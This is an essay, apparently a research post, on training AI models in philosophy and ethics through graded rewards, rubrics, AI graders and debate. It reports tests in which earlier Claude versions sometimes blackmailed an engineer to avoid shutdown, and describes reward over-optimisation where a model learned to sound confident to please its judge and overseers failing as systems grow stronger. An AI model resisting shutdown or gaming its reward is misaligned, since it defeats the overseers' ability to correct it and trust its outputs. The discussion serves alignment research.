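Philosophy majors' advantage on the law school test is about two points, 157 against 155. Only some students take these tests, so the averages could also be misleading if the weaker philosophy students didn't take them. If that were the case, a high SAT score should predict test-taking more strongly among philosophy majors than among other majors, but Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign of this.

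Their main worry is that the SAT has no logic section, so philosophy majors may have started with an advantage in logic that the adjustment missed. The philosophy majors' ordinary quantitative result does suggest that they weren't merely keener or better at taking tests, because then they should have pulled ahead there too.

This is fairly good evidence that studying philosophy improves verbal and logical reasoning. But the students practised on questions without agreed answers and improved on admissions tests, where every question has an answer key. AI developers need training on questions with known answers to improve a model's work on questions without them. The study also does not show that anyone's views about ethics became more accurate.

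### The feedback philosophers get

Philosophers get feedback on their work, and some of it is accurate. The table lists the main sources of feedback, an AI equivalent for each, and a rough guess at how many examples one person receives in a lifetime.

| Source of feedback | AI equivalent | Examples per career |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples and similar objections | A second model looks for cases that a proposed principle gets wrong | 8,000 |
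| Contradictions among one's own claims | A program compares a model's answers to related questions | 1,600 |
| Teachers' comments on essays | A person or a model marks individual steps of an argument | 1,000 |
| Referees' reports | A reward model learns from journals' decisions | 160 |
| Exercises in logic and other checkable subjects | A verifier marks the answers | 1,000 |

The guesses are five objections and one contradiction a week, for 40 weeks a year over 40 years; 100 essays with ten comments each; two submissions a year with two reports each; and the exercises from a few courses. They add up to about 12,000 pieces of feedback. DeepSeek's run used roughly 450 times as many graded answers. Even if the guesses are ten times too low, philosophers learn from far fewer examples than the model did.

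One reason may be that each example gives the student more information. A teacher can write that the third step of an essay assumes what the student set out to prove, whereas DeepSeek's reward gave one score to the whole answer. AI training could also score each step separately, but it would still need a marker who can tell good steps from bad. Human teachers learned to do this from earlier teachers, so they may pass on shared mistakes.

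Philosophers can often find a counterexample quickly, but it persuades only people who accept the verdict about the case. Anyone who says that the person looking at the stopped clock knows the time can keep the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A model could generate thousands of such cases overnight, but somebody would then have to judge which ones succeed, and the trolley experiments suggest that these judgments may depend on the order in which the cases are presented.

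Contradictions are a more dependable sign of error, because if two of a philosopher's claims contradict each other, at least one is false, whatever anyone's intuitions are. The philosopher still has to decide which claim to give up. Logic exercises have answer keys, but they teach students to judge whether a conclusion follows, not whether the premises are true.

Journal referees look at premises, but their reports can take months, and two referees may recommend opposite decisions. A reward model trained on journals' decisions would also learn the preferences of a particular generation of editors. Philosophers get much of their other feedback from talking to one another. *Forming Impressions*, a series of blog posts on expertise and intuition, describes much of philosophy as philosophers persuading each other to adopt intuitions they regard as better. This can change how a philosopher sees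 a case, but only the people doing the persuading check whether the new intuition is better.

Human philosophers are therefore a weaker counterexample to Dai's first premise than they seemed. The premise is that fast progress needs plenty of good data or good feedback. Philosophers get useful feedback on their reasoning, and studying philosophy does seem to improve it. But they get very little feedback on whether their moral verdicts are true, and the experiments showed hardly any sign that training even makes those verdicts steadier.

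### The argument from evolution

Bentham's Bulldog gives a more radical reason for optimism. If humans came to know some philosophy even though evolution never selected for it, a sufficiently intelligent AI might do so without being trained specifically in philosophy.

His simplest example, the stars beyond the visible universe, is poor evidence for this, because evolution did select for a very similar habit, which is to assume that things out of sight still exist. An animal that assumed a leopard had ceased to exist once it went behind a bush would not have survived long. The belief about stars applies the same habit to things that nobody can check. This shows that people can extend a reliable habit to an uncheckable question when the question closely resembles checkable ones.

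He also claims that philosophers know some less obvious things, such as that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, is not the right moral view. Survival never depended on knowing this, so it would be a better example. But philosophers believe it mainly because the theory conflicts with their intuitions, and the dispute is about whether evolution gave people reliable intuitions on such matters. On some moral questions, selection may have pushed people away from the truth. Parents who cared more about their own children than about strangers' children left more descendants, whether or not all children matter equally.

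One explanation of moral knowledge is that moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, so people naturally have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this can't explain how people know whether God exists or what the nature of time is, since neither depends on human attitudes. His reply works only if people have such knowledge, and philosophers still disagree about both subjects.

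Evolution gave humans brains that could learn philosophy, but people also needed language, writing, teachers and opponents. Humans existed for a couple of hundred thousand years before anyone wrote down a philosophical argument. Without the kinds of feedback in the table, human intelligence may not have produced much philosophy.

Models get some of this inheritance from the text they train on, which helps the case for AI. Bentham's Bulldog points out that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. Models could also pick up human biases from that text, though he expects a superintelligent AI to be free of the usual ones. The experiments on philosophers are a reason for caution, because years of training in careful reasoning did not remove the effects of order and wording on their judgments.

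He raises two other doubts himself. Better reasoning might only make a model's beliefs more consistent, leaving it wrong if it started from the wrong intuitions. And some knowledge, such as why pain is bad, might require conscious experience. In that case, he suggests, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. Overall, he finds it unclear whether a general superintelligence would also be exceptionally good at philosophy.

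The comparison also depends on how broad the training is. Human ancestors had to find food, judge whom to trust and bring up children, so being able to reason about almost anything would have been useful. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code covers much less, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains were largely limited to the kinds of task its reward measured.

Developers can aim at philosophical competence directly, which Bentham's Bulldog counts as an advantage but which could also be a disadvantage. Evolution did not reward philosophy, so our ancestors could not learn to get a reward for it without doing it well. Developers who reward it need some measure of good philosophy, and a model can learn to exploit the measure's flaws. His argument therefore supports training models on a wide range of checkable tasks, then testing whether their philosophy has improved, more than it supports rewarding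 philosophy itself.

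## Expert judgment as a reward

Much of the feedback philosophers get is other people's opinions of their arguments. Developers can train a model on such opinions too, but they first have to turn the opinions into scores, because a training loop like DeepSeek's needs a score for every answer. No panel of philosophers could mark that many answers, so in practice the philosophers would judge a sample or write down what a good answer should contain, and another model would do the rest of the marking.

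### From comparisons to scores

Marks out of ten tend to bunch together, so developers often ask graders which of two essays is better. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns the replies into a scale. It gives each essay a strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

Suppose three out of four graders prefer A to B. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's strength has to exceed B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. If three out of four also prefer B to C, the formula predicts that nine out of ten will prefer A to C.

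A reward model extends this scale to essays that nobody has compared. It reads a question and an answer and outputs a strength. Developers train it on pairs that people have already judged, adjusting its weights to reduce

$$-\ln P(\text{chosen answer beats rejected answer})$$

across all the pairs. After that it can score as many answers as a training run produces.

All this assumes that the graders share one scale. Suppose a third of them rank three essays A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The formula fits these preferences best when all three essays have the same strength. Two essays also get the same strength if every analytic philosopher on a panel prefers the first and an equal number of phenomenologists prefer the second. A reward model would learn the same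 thing from that panel as from one that couldn't tell the essays apart.

Some versions of Bradley-Terry allow for ties. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) multiplies the second term in the denominator by a number $\nu$ greater than 1, which lowers each essay's chance of winning. With $\nu = 1.5$, two equally strong essays each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. With $\nu = 1$, the formula is Bradley-Terry again. A tie shows that the judge was undecided but not why.

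### Scoring with a rubric

A comparison tells the model that one essay is better without telling it what was wrong with the other. A *rubric*, which is a list of weighted criteria, gives reasons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the score as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between questions with long and short rubrics. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the key, the formula reduces to an ordinary checkable reward.

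They tested the method on medicine and science, with about 20,000 questions in each. A language model wrote a separate rubric for every question, usually after seeing a reference answer. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per question, GPT-4o mini scored them, and the GRPO algorithm used the scores to update the model. In the main baseline, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The GPQA-Diamond result is stronger evidence because that test has an answer key, whereas GPT-4o mini graded the HealthBench answers as well as the training answers.

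A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| Source of the training signal | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| Imitation of experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that had not seen a reference answer | 32.0% |
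| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that had seen a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer to the judge's rating gained about 8 points, and adding both gained 12. Philosophers can write rubrics, but disputed questions have no reference answer that everybody accepts, so the 8-point gain is the better guide to what they could hope for.

One question in the medical set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The two most heavily weighted criteria require the right formula and the right dose, so the rubric largely checks the response against a known answer. It is hard to see what the corresponding criteria would be for Newcomb's problem, which asks whether to take one box or two.

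Weighting the criteria by importance mattered surprisingly little. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 38.8% when they removed the importance labels, compared with 37.2% with the full rubric. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Apparently the model gained more from a long list than from a carefully weighted one. In the best variant, the judge saw the whole list and gave one overall rating, rather than scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores.

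### Rubrics since 2025

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys later extensions of rubrics. Some rubrics cover each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, to catch a correct result that rests on a flawed argument. Others change during training, and the model helps write the standards it will have to meet. This is a little closer to Dai's picture of philosophy, in which people revise how they judge arguments as they go. But nothing outside the model guarantees that a revised standard is better, and the score would also rise if the standard became easier.

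Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, apply rubrics to building interactive web pages, where many different programs can satisfy the same request. A page with the wrong format or broken source code gets a reward of 0, one that would crash when run gets 0.1, and one that passes these checks gets a rubric score between 0.2 and 1. The judge also locates the code responsible for each fault. If an answer is worse than average for its group, training penalizes the faulty passages three times as heavily as unrelated ones. If it is better than average, the faulty passages get no extra credit. This training raised the pass rate on one benchmark from about 27% to 41%.

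A philosophical version could give 0 to any essay that invents a quotation or an anatomical fact, and grade the argument only if the essay passes that check. The judge could also point to the sentence where a word such as "promise" changes meaning, so that training doesn't punish the sound paragraphs around it. But the web-page criteria describe observable behaviour, such as a panel opening when the user clicks a button. A criterion like "quotes Hume accurately" can be checked in a similar way, unlike "answers the strongest objection".

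In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) avoided scoring essays for most of their training. They took about 20,000 examples in which one response to a request had been preferred to another, showed a model both responses in random order, and rewarded it for picking the preferred one. A simple program can check that choice. Training only on these questions made the model's answers very short, so they added a small amount of ordinary training against a reward model. Across seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and following instructions, their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 points, compared with 37.47 when trained against the reward model alone. A model without built-in reasoning gained only half a point.

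Practice at judging responses also improved the model's writing or, in Dai's terms, training on evaluation also helped with proposing. Developers could try the same training with pairs of philosophy essays. However, the program would be checking the model's choice against somebody's preference, so the reward would be "verifiable" in a weaker sense than in mathematics.

### Two essays on Newcomb's problem

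Suppose a model has written two essays on Newcomb's problem. Essay A argues for taking only the closed box, and essay B argues for taking both. A philosopher marks them with this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the case for each choice accurately | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the best objection to its own view | 3 | Yes | No |
| Tests its principle on a second example | 3 | No | Yes |
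| Admits what it has left unsettled | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 12 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

Another grader, who would take both boxes, adds a fifth criterion, "reaches the right conclusion", with a weight of 4. Essay A now scores 9/16, or 0.56, and essay B scores 12/16, or 0.75. The essays haven't changed, but training will now make essays like B more likely and essays like A less likely. Any weight above 1 would reverse the order, because A was only one point ahead.

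A mixed panel distorts the scores less. If a panel were split like the respondents to the PhilPapers survey, 39 to 31 in favour of taking both boxes, and each member added the same criterion in favour of their own answer, essay A would stay ahead, with an average of 0.67 to essay B's 0.64. The added criteria nearly cancel out because philosophers are nearly evenly split on this problem, but they wouldn't on a question where 80% of the panel agreed.

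A fair-minded grader would leave out the fifth criterion, but a less obvious criterion can have the same effect. "Explains why leaving $1,000 on the table cannot change what is in the closed box" sounds like a test of understanding, but an essay that defends taking one box will struggle to meet it. Even "answers the best objection to its own view" can be biased, because a philosopher who takes both boxes probably thinks that nobody has ever answered the best objection to taking one.

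### Grading skill apart from agreement

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, is the largest attempt to write down what good moral reasoning looks like. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers, with weights from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria. The criteria include whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, explains how it weighs them and gives usable advice. They are not supposed to require a particular verdict.

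Philosophers can apply these rubrics fairly consistently. Two experts separately marked three AI models' answers to 100 of the dilemmas, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If they would agree half the time by chance, 0.75 means they agreed 87.5% of the time. An AI judge then did the same marking with reasonable accuracy. The cheap model the project chose cost $1.91 and the best one cost $156.12, so price need not rule out using rubrics like these in training.

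This agreement is about whether an answer meets an existing criterion. Two philosophers can agree that an essay on abortion never mentions the moral status of the fetus and still disagree about how much that matters. A rubric moves much of the disagreement between graders from marking answers to writing the criteria, where kappa can't measure it.

*MoReBench* also tested whether its rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality essays defending a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group wrote high-quality essays defending the opposite conclusion. The rubrics distinguished the three levels of quality, but the high-quality essays on opposite sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

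The random assignment weakens this evidence. Even if every rubric favoured its author's own answer, each group would have defended that answer in about half the dilemmas, so the bias would help both groups equally and their averages would still match. A better test would record which conclusion each rubric's author accepts, then compare the scores of essays that agree with the author to those of essays that don't. The experiment shows that the rubrics can reward good work on either side of a question, but it can't rule out bias in individual rubrics.

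The wording of a rubric can also change scores substantially. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that 44% of the human-written rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general enough to allow for different good answers. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. In a comparison on 100 dilemmas, considerations found only in the AI-written rubrics outnumbered those found only in the human-written ones by more than two to one. Some of these extra considerations may be padding, but a good point that the rubric's author overlooked earns no reward, so training does not encourage the model to keep making it.

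Other projects have asked people for an overall opinion. According to the same paper, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, and Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that models' moral reasoning was at or above the human level under favourable conditions. Overall ratings avoid the problem of an incomplete list, but good prose can raise them more easily than it can raise scores based on a list.

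### When traditions reject each other's standards

The graders considered so far at least agree on what an argument is, but graders from different philosophical traditions might not. An analytic philosopher marking an essay about the promise to a dead friend might ask for explicit premises. A phenomenologist might ask for a faithful description of what it is like to feel bound to someone who has died, and might count numbered premises as a failure to attend to that experience.

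As described earlier, averaging their marks under GRPO can let even a narrow majority set the direction of training. Taking the lower of the two marks avoids this. Suppose one essay gets 0.9 from the analytic philosopher and 0.2 from the phenomenologist, while another gets 0.5 from each. The average favours the first essay, 0.55 to 0.50, but the lower mark favours the second, 0.5 to 0.2. A model trained on the lower mark would learn to write essays that neither philosopher rejects. It would probably lose what each tradition does best, since each is likely to mark down the other's most distinctive work.

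It seems better to give each tradition its own graders and tell the model which standard applies. A small companion set to *MoReBench* takes a similar approach with 150 dilemmas. Experts wrote each rubric strictly from within one of five moral theories. The models did best with Kant's ethics and Bentham's utilitarianism, averaging about 65%, and worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics, at 58%. All five theories are standard topics in analytic departments, so this is an easier case than phenomenology, for which phenomenologists would have to write the rubrics.

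Separate standards could also share a first stage like the one for web pages, because specialists in both traditions object to misquotation and can recognise an essay that contradicts itself by accident. Only essays that passed this stage would go to the specialists. The model could then learn to work well in each tradition, and users would choose between them. But the model would not help someone who wanted to know which tradition was right about the promise.

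### Training models on ethics

Early work, such as Delphi (2021), trained models to match people's judgments of whether actions in everyday situations were acceptable. Delphi was influential because it showed how much ordinary moral opinion a language model could absorb. Later benchmarks such as *MoReBench* shifted attention from agreement with those judgments to the models' reasoning.

Reinforcement learning makes the choice of target easier to see. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow a chosen moral theory. In one of their dilemmas, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled each action according to each theory. It labelled killing the enemy as the utilitarian choice and refusing as the choice under deontology and virtue ethics. The reward was +3 for the action the chosen theory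 favours, −1 for the other and −3 for no clear decision. Qwen3-4B also got up to 2 points for using the theory's vocabulary.

After training the model on 119 dilemmas, the researchers tested it on 50 new ones without telling it which theory to use. On a scale from 0 to 1, its preference for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964. In a separate run for deontology, its preference for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657, then declined. The run for virtue ethics, which the model already favoured, produced no improvement. These are the best scores at any point in training, so they slightly overstate the effect.

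Once someone has chosen a theory, an answer in ethics can be nearly as checkable as one in mathematics. The same method will train a utilitarian or a deontologist, so its success with one is no evidence for that theory. An and Du capped the vocabulary reward so that the right words could never make up for the wrong action. But GRPO compares answers within a group, and once all the answers in a group choose the favoured action, only their vocabulary can earn them different rewards. The model then learns from that dilemma only to use more of the listed words.

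In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic described trying to stop its model Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which earlier versions sometimes did in fictional tests. Training Claude on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

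They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This worked as well as the best training on the test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the benefits extended further beyond the tests. Most of the effect depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it.

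These experiments mostly trained the model to imitate good examples instead of rewarding its own attempts, although Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects. The results give some support to the idea that reasons teach a model more than verdicts do. But when the researchers selected the training examples with the company's preference model, the kind of reward model described above, the results were worse than with the simple filter that had left misbehaviour at 15%. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for situations in which an AI acts on its own.

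The tests cover blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which almost every moral theory condemns. The constitution served as the standard, and the experiments did not test whether it was correct. Testing these behaviors fits Carlsmith's advice to deal with the obvious cases first, but the results do not show whether such training would help with questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

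### A model that learned to sound decisive

A model trained on judges' marks for its essays can easily over-optimise for those marks. Suppose judges tend to give higher marks to confident essays, perhaps because good philosophers often write confidently. The model can then raise its score by writing more confidently, which is easier than finding better arguments.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured something close to this in moral reasoning. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that in each one a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments at a time from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. The same model then judged the arguments, comparing every pair in both orders using a guide that covered 15 aspects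 of argument quality. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

The judge seemed reliable before training. When it compared pairs of arguments that people had already rated, it preferred the same argument in both orders about two thirds of the time. In those cases, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, rising to 93.3% where people had a strong preference. Nobody checked whether it was equally good at judging the model's own arguments, which training would change.

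The model came out of training with a different style. It used "must" and "should" far more, gave fewer reasons introduced by "because", and made fewer concessions. The judge had favoured "must" and "should" above every other feature of style that the researchers measured. On tests from outside the training set, the results were:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
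| Gives indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Takes the narrator's side, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became less sensitive to order, which also swayed professional philosophers in the trolley experiments, and it gave more direct advice. But its judgment did not improve. It still tended to agree with whoever was telling the story, and it got slightly worse at the fables, the only one of these tests with an answer key.

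Unlike a textbook case of over-optimisation, this one can't show the reward going up, because a tournament only ranks the eight arguments against each other, and the average reward doesn't measure whether the whole group has improved. The evidence is therefore indirect. When a feature of style was clearly linked to the reward, it usually changed in the direction the judge favoured. The drop on the fables is also small, and the researchers trained only one size of model, but they found the same pattern in two variants of the experiment, one of which replaced the novels with invented dilemmas.

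They had tried to prevent a familiar kind of cheating, in which answers get longer because judges like long answers. An argument lost points if it was longer than the average for its group of eight. This safeguard failed because a penalty relative to the group's own average cannot stop all eight arguments from growing together, and they grew from 780 to 1,078 words. The researchers attributed the growth to the new style rather than to an attempt to exploit the judge.

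Assigning the model a theory did not prevent the change of style either. The change was much the same under all five theories, and arguments written from a Kantian standpoint even used less Kantian vocabulary than before. A developer who hoped to preserve several traditions by giving each its own prompt could end up with a model that defends all of them in the same confident style. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that such training could produce persuasive rationalisations for whatever verdict somebody wanted.

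Developers can stop training early, as DeepSeek did with its reward models, or bring in a new judge from time to time. To know when to stop, they need a test that the judge's preferences have not shaped. The fables served as that test here. For a disputed question in ethics, the only test may be another panel of graders, who may also like confident essays.

### What graders have taught models so far

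In medicine, training with rubrics has made a model's answers include more of what physicians look for. In ethics, rewards based on judgments of a model's answers have changed which theory it follows and how firmly it states its conclusions. Training on choices accompanied by explanations has also made Claude much less likely to commit blackmail in a test.

None of these ethics experiments used philosophers' grades as the reward. An and Du took their labels from Claude, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the model judge itself, and Kutasov and colleagues relied on Claude's reading of a company document. Philosophers wrote the *MoReBench* rubrics for a test, although half of its dilemmas are public and a developer could train on them. The experiments' successes and failures therefore don't show how well philosophers' grades would work as a reward.

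A fair trial would train a model on some of those rubrics, then ask philosophers who didn't help write them to compare its essays with those of the same model without this training. The graders would not know which model wrote each essay, would see each pair in both orders, and would grade essays on both sides of every question. If they preferred the trained model's essays even when they rejected the conclusions, that would be good evidence that it had learned a skill other philosophers recognise. The trial would not show whether the graders could recognise philosophy better than their own.

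## Whether good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce

How much expert judgment can improve a model depends on the *generation-evaluation gap*, the difference between how hard it is to produce a good answer and how hard it is to recognise one. Most readers can tell that a novel is good without being able to write one like it. Graders would be little help once a model writes better philosophy than they do, unless they can recognise work better than their own.

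### A definition that researchers can test

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the gap by an experiment. A model writes several answers to a question and picks the one it ranks highest. If $Q$ is the true quality of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{gap} = \text{average } Q \text{ of the picked answers} - \text{average } Q \text{ of all the answers}$$

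When the model picks between two answers, the gap is the product of two numbers. The first is the average difference in quality between the answers in a pair. The second is the fraction of pairs in which the model prefers the better answer, minus the half it would get by guessing. Pairs with a larger difference in quality count for more in that fraction.

Suppose half of a model's essays have a quality of 0.8 and half 0.4. Two essays chosen at random differ by 0.4 half the time, so the average difference is 0.2. If the model identifies the better essay in 75% of the pairs that differ, the gap is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 0.05, and keeping the essay it prefers from each pair raises the average quality from 0.60 to 0.65.

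Training can close the gap by making the essays equally good or by making their differences too small for the judge to detect. It can also produce essays that look better than they are. The judge may then prefer the worse essay more than half the time. This makes the gap negative, so further training lowers the essays' quality, which is another case of over-optimisation.

Measuring any of this requires a source for $Q$. For their study of short stories, Motwani and colleagues took quality scores from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the ones they were testing. No such source exists for disputed questions in philosophy, so people who argue about the gap there mostly rely on comparisons with other subjects.

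### Sudoku and chess

A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only means looking through nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Similarly, Lean can quickly check a formal proof that took years to find. But Wei, who uses the Sudoku example, points out that some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that someone invents in a minute would take years to test.

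In chess, checking that a move is the best one can be as hard as finding it. A move is good only if the player has a good answer to every reply, and each of those answers has to be checked in the same way. With about 30 legal moves in each position, three moves by each side give 30⁶, or about 729 million, lines of play. In 1981, computer scientists proved that when chess is extended to boards of any size, no method can always decide who wins in time that grows only as a power of the board's size. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the ordinary board, because its size is fixed, but nobody can search every line of play on that board either.

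Bad moves are often much easier to check. If a move loses the queen, a stronger player can show this with a single reply.

Chess players get around the difficulty by consulting a program that plays far better than they do. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* tests models on 100 positions that each have a single best move, as determined by the chess engine Stockfish. People trust Stockfish because it wins games, but philosophy has no equivalent, since nobody can settle who the best philosopher is by holding a tournament.

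### Is a good argument like a good move?

Dai's account of philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests that checking a philosophical argument is more like checking a chess move than a completed Sudoku. In mathematics, he wrote, a proof settles the debate, apart from perhaps a couple of rounds to find and fix mistakes. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds that is always enough. An argument succeeds only if every objection can be answered, but each answer may face a further objection, so a grader who stops after three rounds may miss a decisive objection in the fourth.

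He also compared philosophy to a theoretical machine devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The machine can revise its output as often as it likes, and it solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right. It may have reached the right answer already, but an observer can never tell whether another revision is coming.

People who discuss these ideas online have raised a good objection. If the only reason to believe that a chess move is best is that somebody tried all the others, nobody learns much about chess from the result. Knowledge worth having comes with reasons, and people can usually follow those reasons faster than anyone could discover them. Nobody found Turing's proof about programs until 1936, but students now learn it in an afternoon.

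Telescopes can't confirm everything in a space probe's photographs. Checking the black geysers on Neptune's largest moon, for example, would take another probe. People still believe the photographs because cameras aren't trained to persuade them. A model trained to please graders is less trustworthy, because its training may have selected arguments whose faults the graders can't see.

Good criticism seems easier to recognise than to produce, but the evidence that this also holds for correct theories is much weaker. It takes only a minute to see the point of the stopped clock case, though finding it took ingenuity. It is much harder to tell whether a theory will survive objections that nobody has raised yet. Hume's contemporaries could follow every step of his argument about induction without seeing what later philosophers came to regard as its false premise.

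### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog, in his guest post for Forethought in July 2026, proposed a way to use the gap repeatedly. Human philosophers would design tests and grade AIs on their skill, and developers would use the grades to train AIs somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. He calls this the escalating ladder. It needs at least four things to be true:

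- Graders can recognise philosophy better than their own.
- Training on their grades improves the philosophy and not only its appearance.
- A model that writes better philosophy also grades it better.
- The standard survives each handover from one generation to the next.

Bentham's Bulldog supports the claim about recognition by saying that it is easier to know that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. That is surely true, but other philosophers have been responding to Parfit's work for decades, which helps readers judge it. A grader on the ladder would face new work by an unknown author.

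The grader would also have to judge which of two essays was better when both were better than anything they could write, because reinforcement learning depends on differences between a model's answers. This is harder than recognising that both essays are better than their own work. A weak chess player can easily tell that two grandmasters are stronger than he is and still not know which of them has just made a mistake.

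Training on grades can go wrong, as it did in the Google DeepMind experiment where a model learned to sound decisive without judging any better. The evidence that better writers make better graders is more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were better critics. But that work also found that larger models' answers were harder to criticise, so each generation of graders would need to improve at least as fast as the essays it grades.

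Small risks at each handover add up over a long ladder. If every step keeps the standard with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, ten steps keep it with a probability of

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To have a 95% chance of keeping the standard through ten steps, each step would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. If every step depended only on the same underlying fact, such as whether the gap exists in philosophy at all, the chance that all ten succeed would still be 0.95. But the later steps may be riskier, because humans can no longer follow the work. If the probability fell by one percentage point per step, from 0.95 to 0.86, the chance that all ten succeed would be about 0.37. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that makes such a decline plausible. The study used four games, and under every method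 it tested, overseers succeeded less often as the system they were overseeing got stronger.

Bentham's Bulldog grants that graders might eventually lose the ability to recognise work better than their own, but would find it a bit surprising if an ability that people show in other fields disappeared abruptly. The ability could also fade gradually, which would be harder to notice. Researchers could study this in chess by starting with graders who play badly, letting each generation grade the next without an engine, and using Stockfish only at the end to measure how much the play had improved.

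Even if training produced ever more skilful philosophers, they might not reach the truth. Bentham's Bulldog hopes they would, because people with enough competence in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and people with enough competence in philosophy might likewise see which moral theories are true. But biologists could also check their theories against fossils and breeding experiments.

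### Why agreement between models may mean little

Using several graders at each step can make the ladder safer. Suppose three graders decide by majority vote, and each keeps the standard with a probability of 0.95. If their failures are independent, at least two of the three keep it with a probability of about 0.993, and the chance of getting through ten steps rises from 0.60 to 0.93. If all three always fail together, the chance stays at 0.60.

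Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several different AIs and trusting them on the subjects where they converge. The value of this also depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and there is no other reason to favour either answer. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Now suppose that on one question in ten, something in their shared training text leads all five to the wrong answer, while on the rest they are still 80% accurate with independent errors. When all five agree, the odds that they are right fall to about 3 to 1.

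Developers train language models on much of the same text, including books, encyclopedia entries and arguments on the internet, and often train one model on the output of another. If most of that text presents a moral view as obvious, the models may all endorse it for that reason.

Agreement between models would mean more, as it did between Church, Gödel and Turing, if the models had learned from different traditions or periods. But a model that had read only phenomenology, or only text from before 1900, might be a worse philosopher than one that had read everything, so developers might have to give up some skill to get that independence.

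### Helping a weaker judge with debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AIs could argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge, human or AI, decides who is right. A judge who would never find a flaw in an argument may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out. In chess, for example, the opponent can name the reply that refutes a move, and the judge can then check that one line instead of searching millions.

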